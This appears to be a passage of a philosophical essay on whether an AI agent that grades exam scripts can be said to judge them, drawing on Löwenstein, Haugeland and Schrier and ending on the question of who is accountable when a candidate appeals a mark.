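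Löwenstein should be more willing to decide whether an artificial agent can judge results. He equates understanding an activity with being able to assess it, and the tests check for that ability. He could insist that real assessment involves concepts, and that the agent only has something that works like them. But he would then need to say what concepts do for an examiner that the agent's substitute doesn't do for the agent. Otherwise, the agent's success should count for as much as the examiner's.

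Smith and Haugeland could accept every result and still deny that the agent was judging. Suppose the examiner has a bored colleague who doesn't care whether his marks are right, but who catches his own slips, recognises essays that lack substance and amends the rubric just as she does. Haugeland might say that such a person could not exist, because someone who didn't care would stop checking. That is a claim about behaviour, and an agent that kept checking without caring would refute it. Or he might say that the colleague gives the right marks without judging, which no test of the marks could refute because it is a claim about what "judging" means.

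A department that only wanted its scripts ranked correctly could ignore that second claim. The claim would matter more if a candidate appealed. Schrier notes that one seems to need a stake in a decision to be accountable for it, both legally and ethically. The department could ask the agent for its reasons and check whether they were good. But a candidate who had lost her degree because of the mark might reasonably want someone capable of regret to answer for it.
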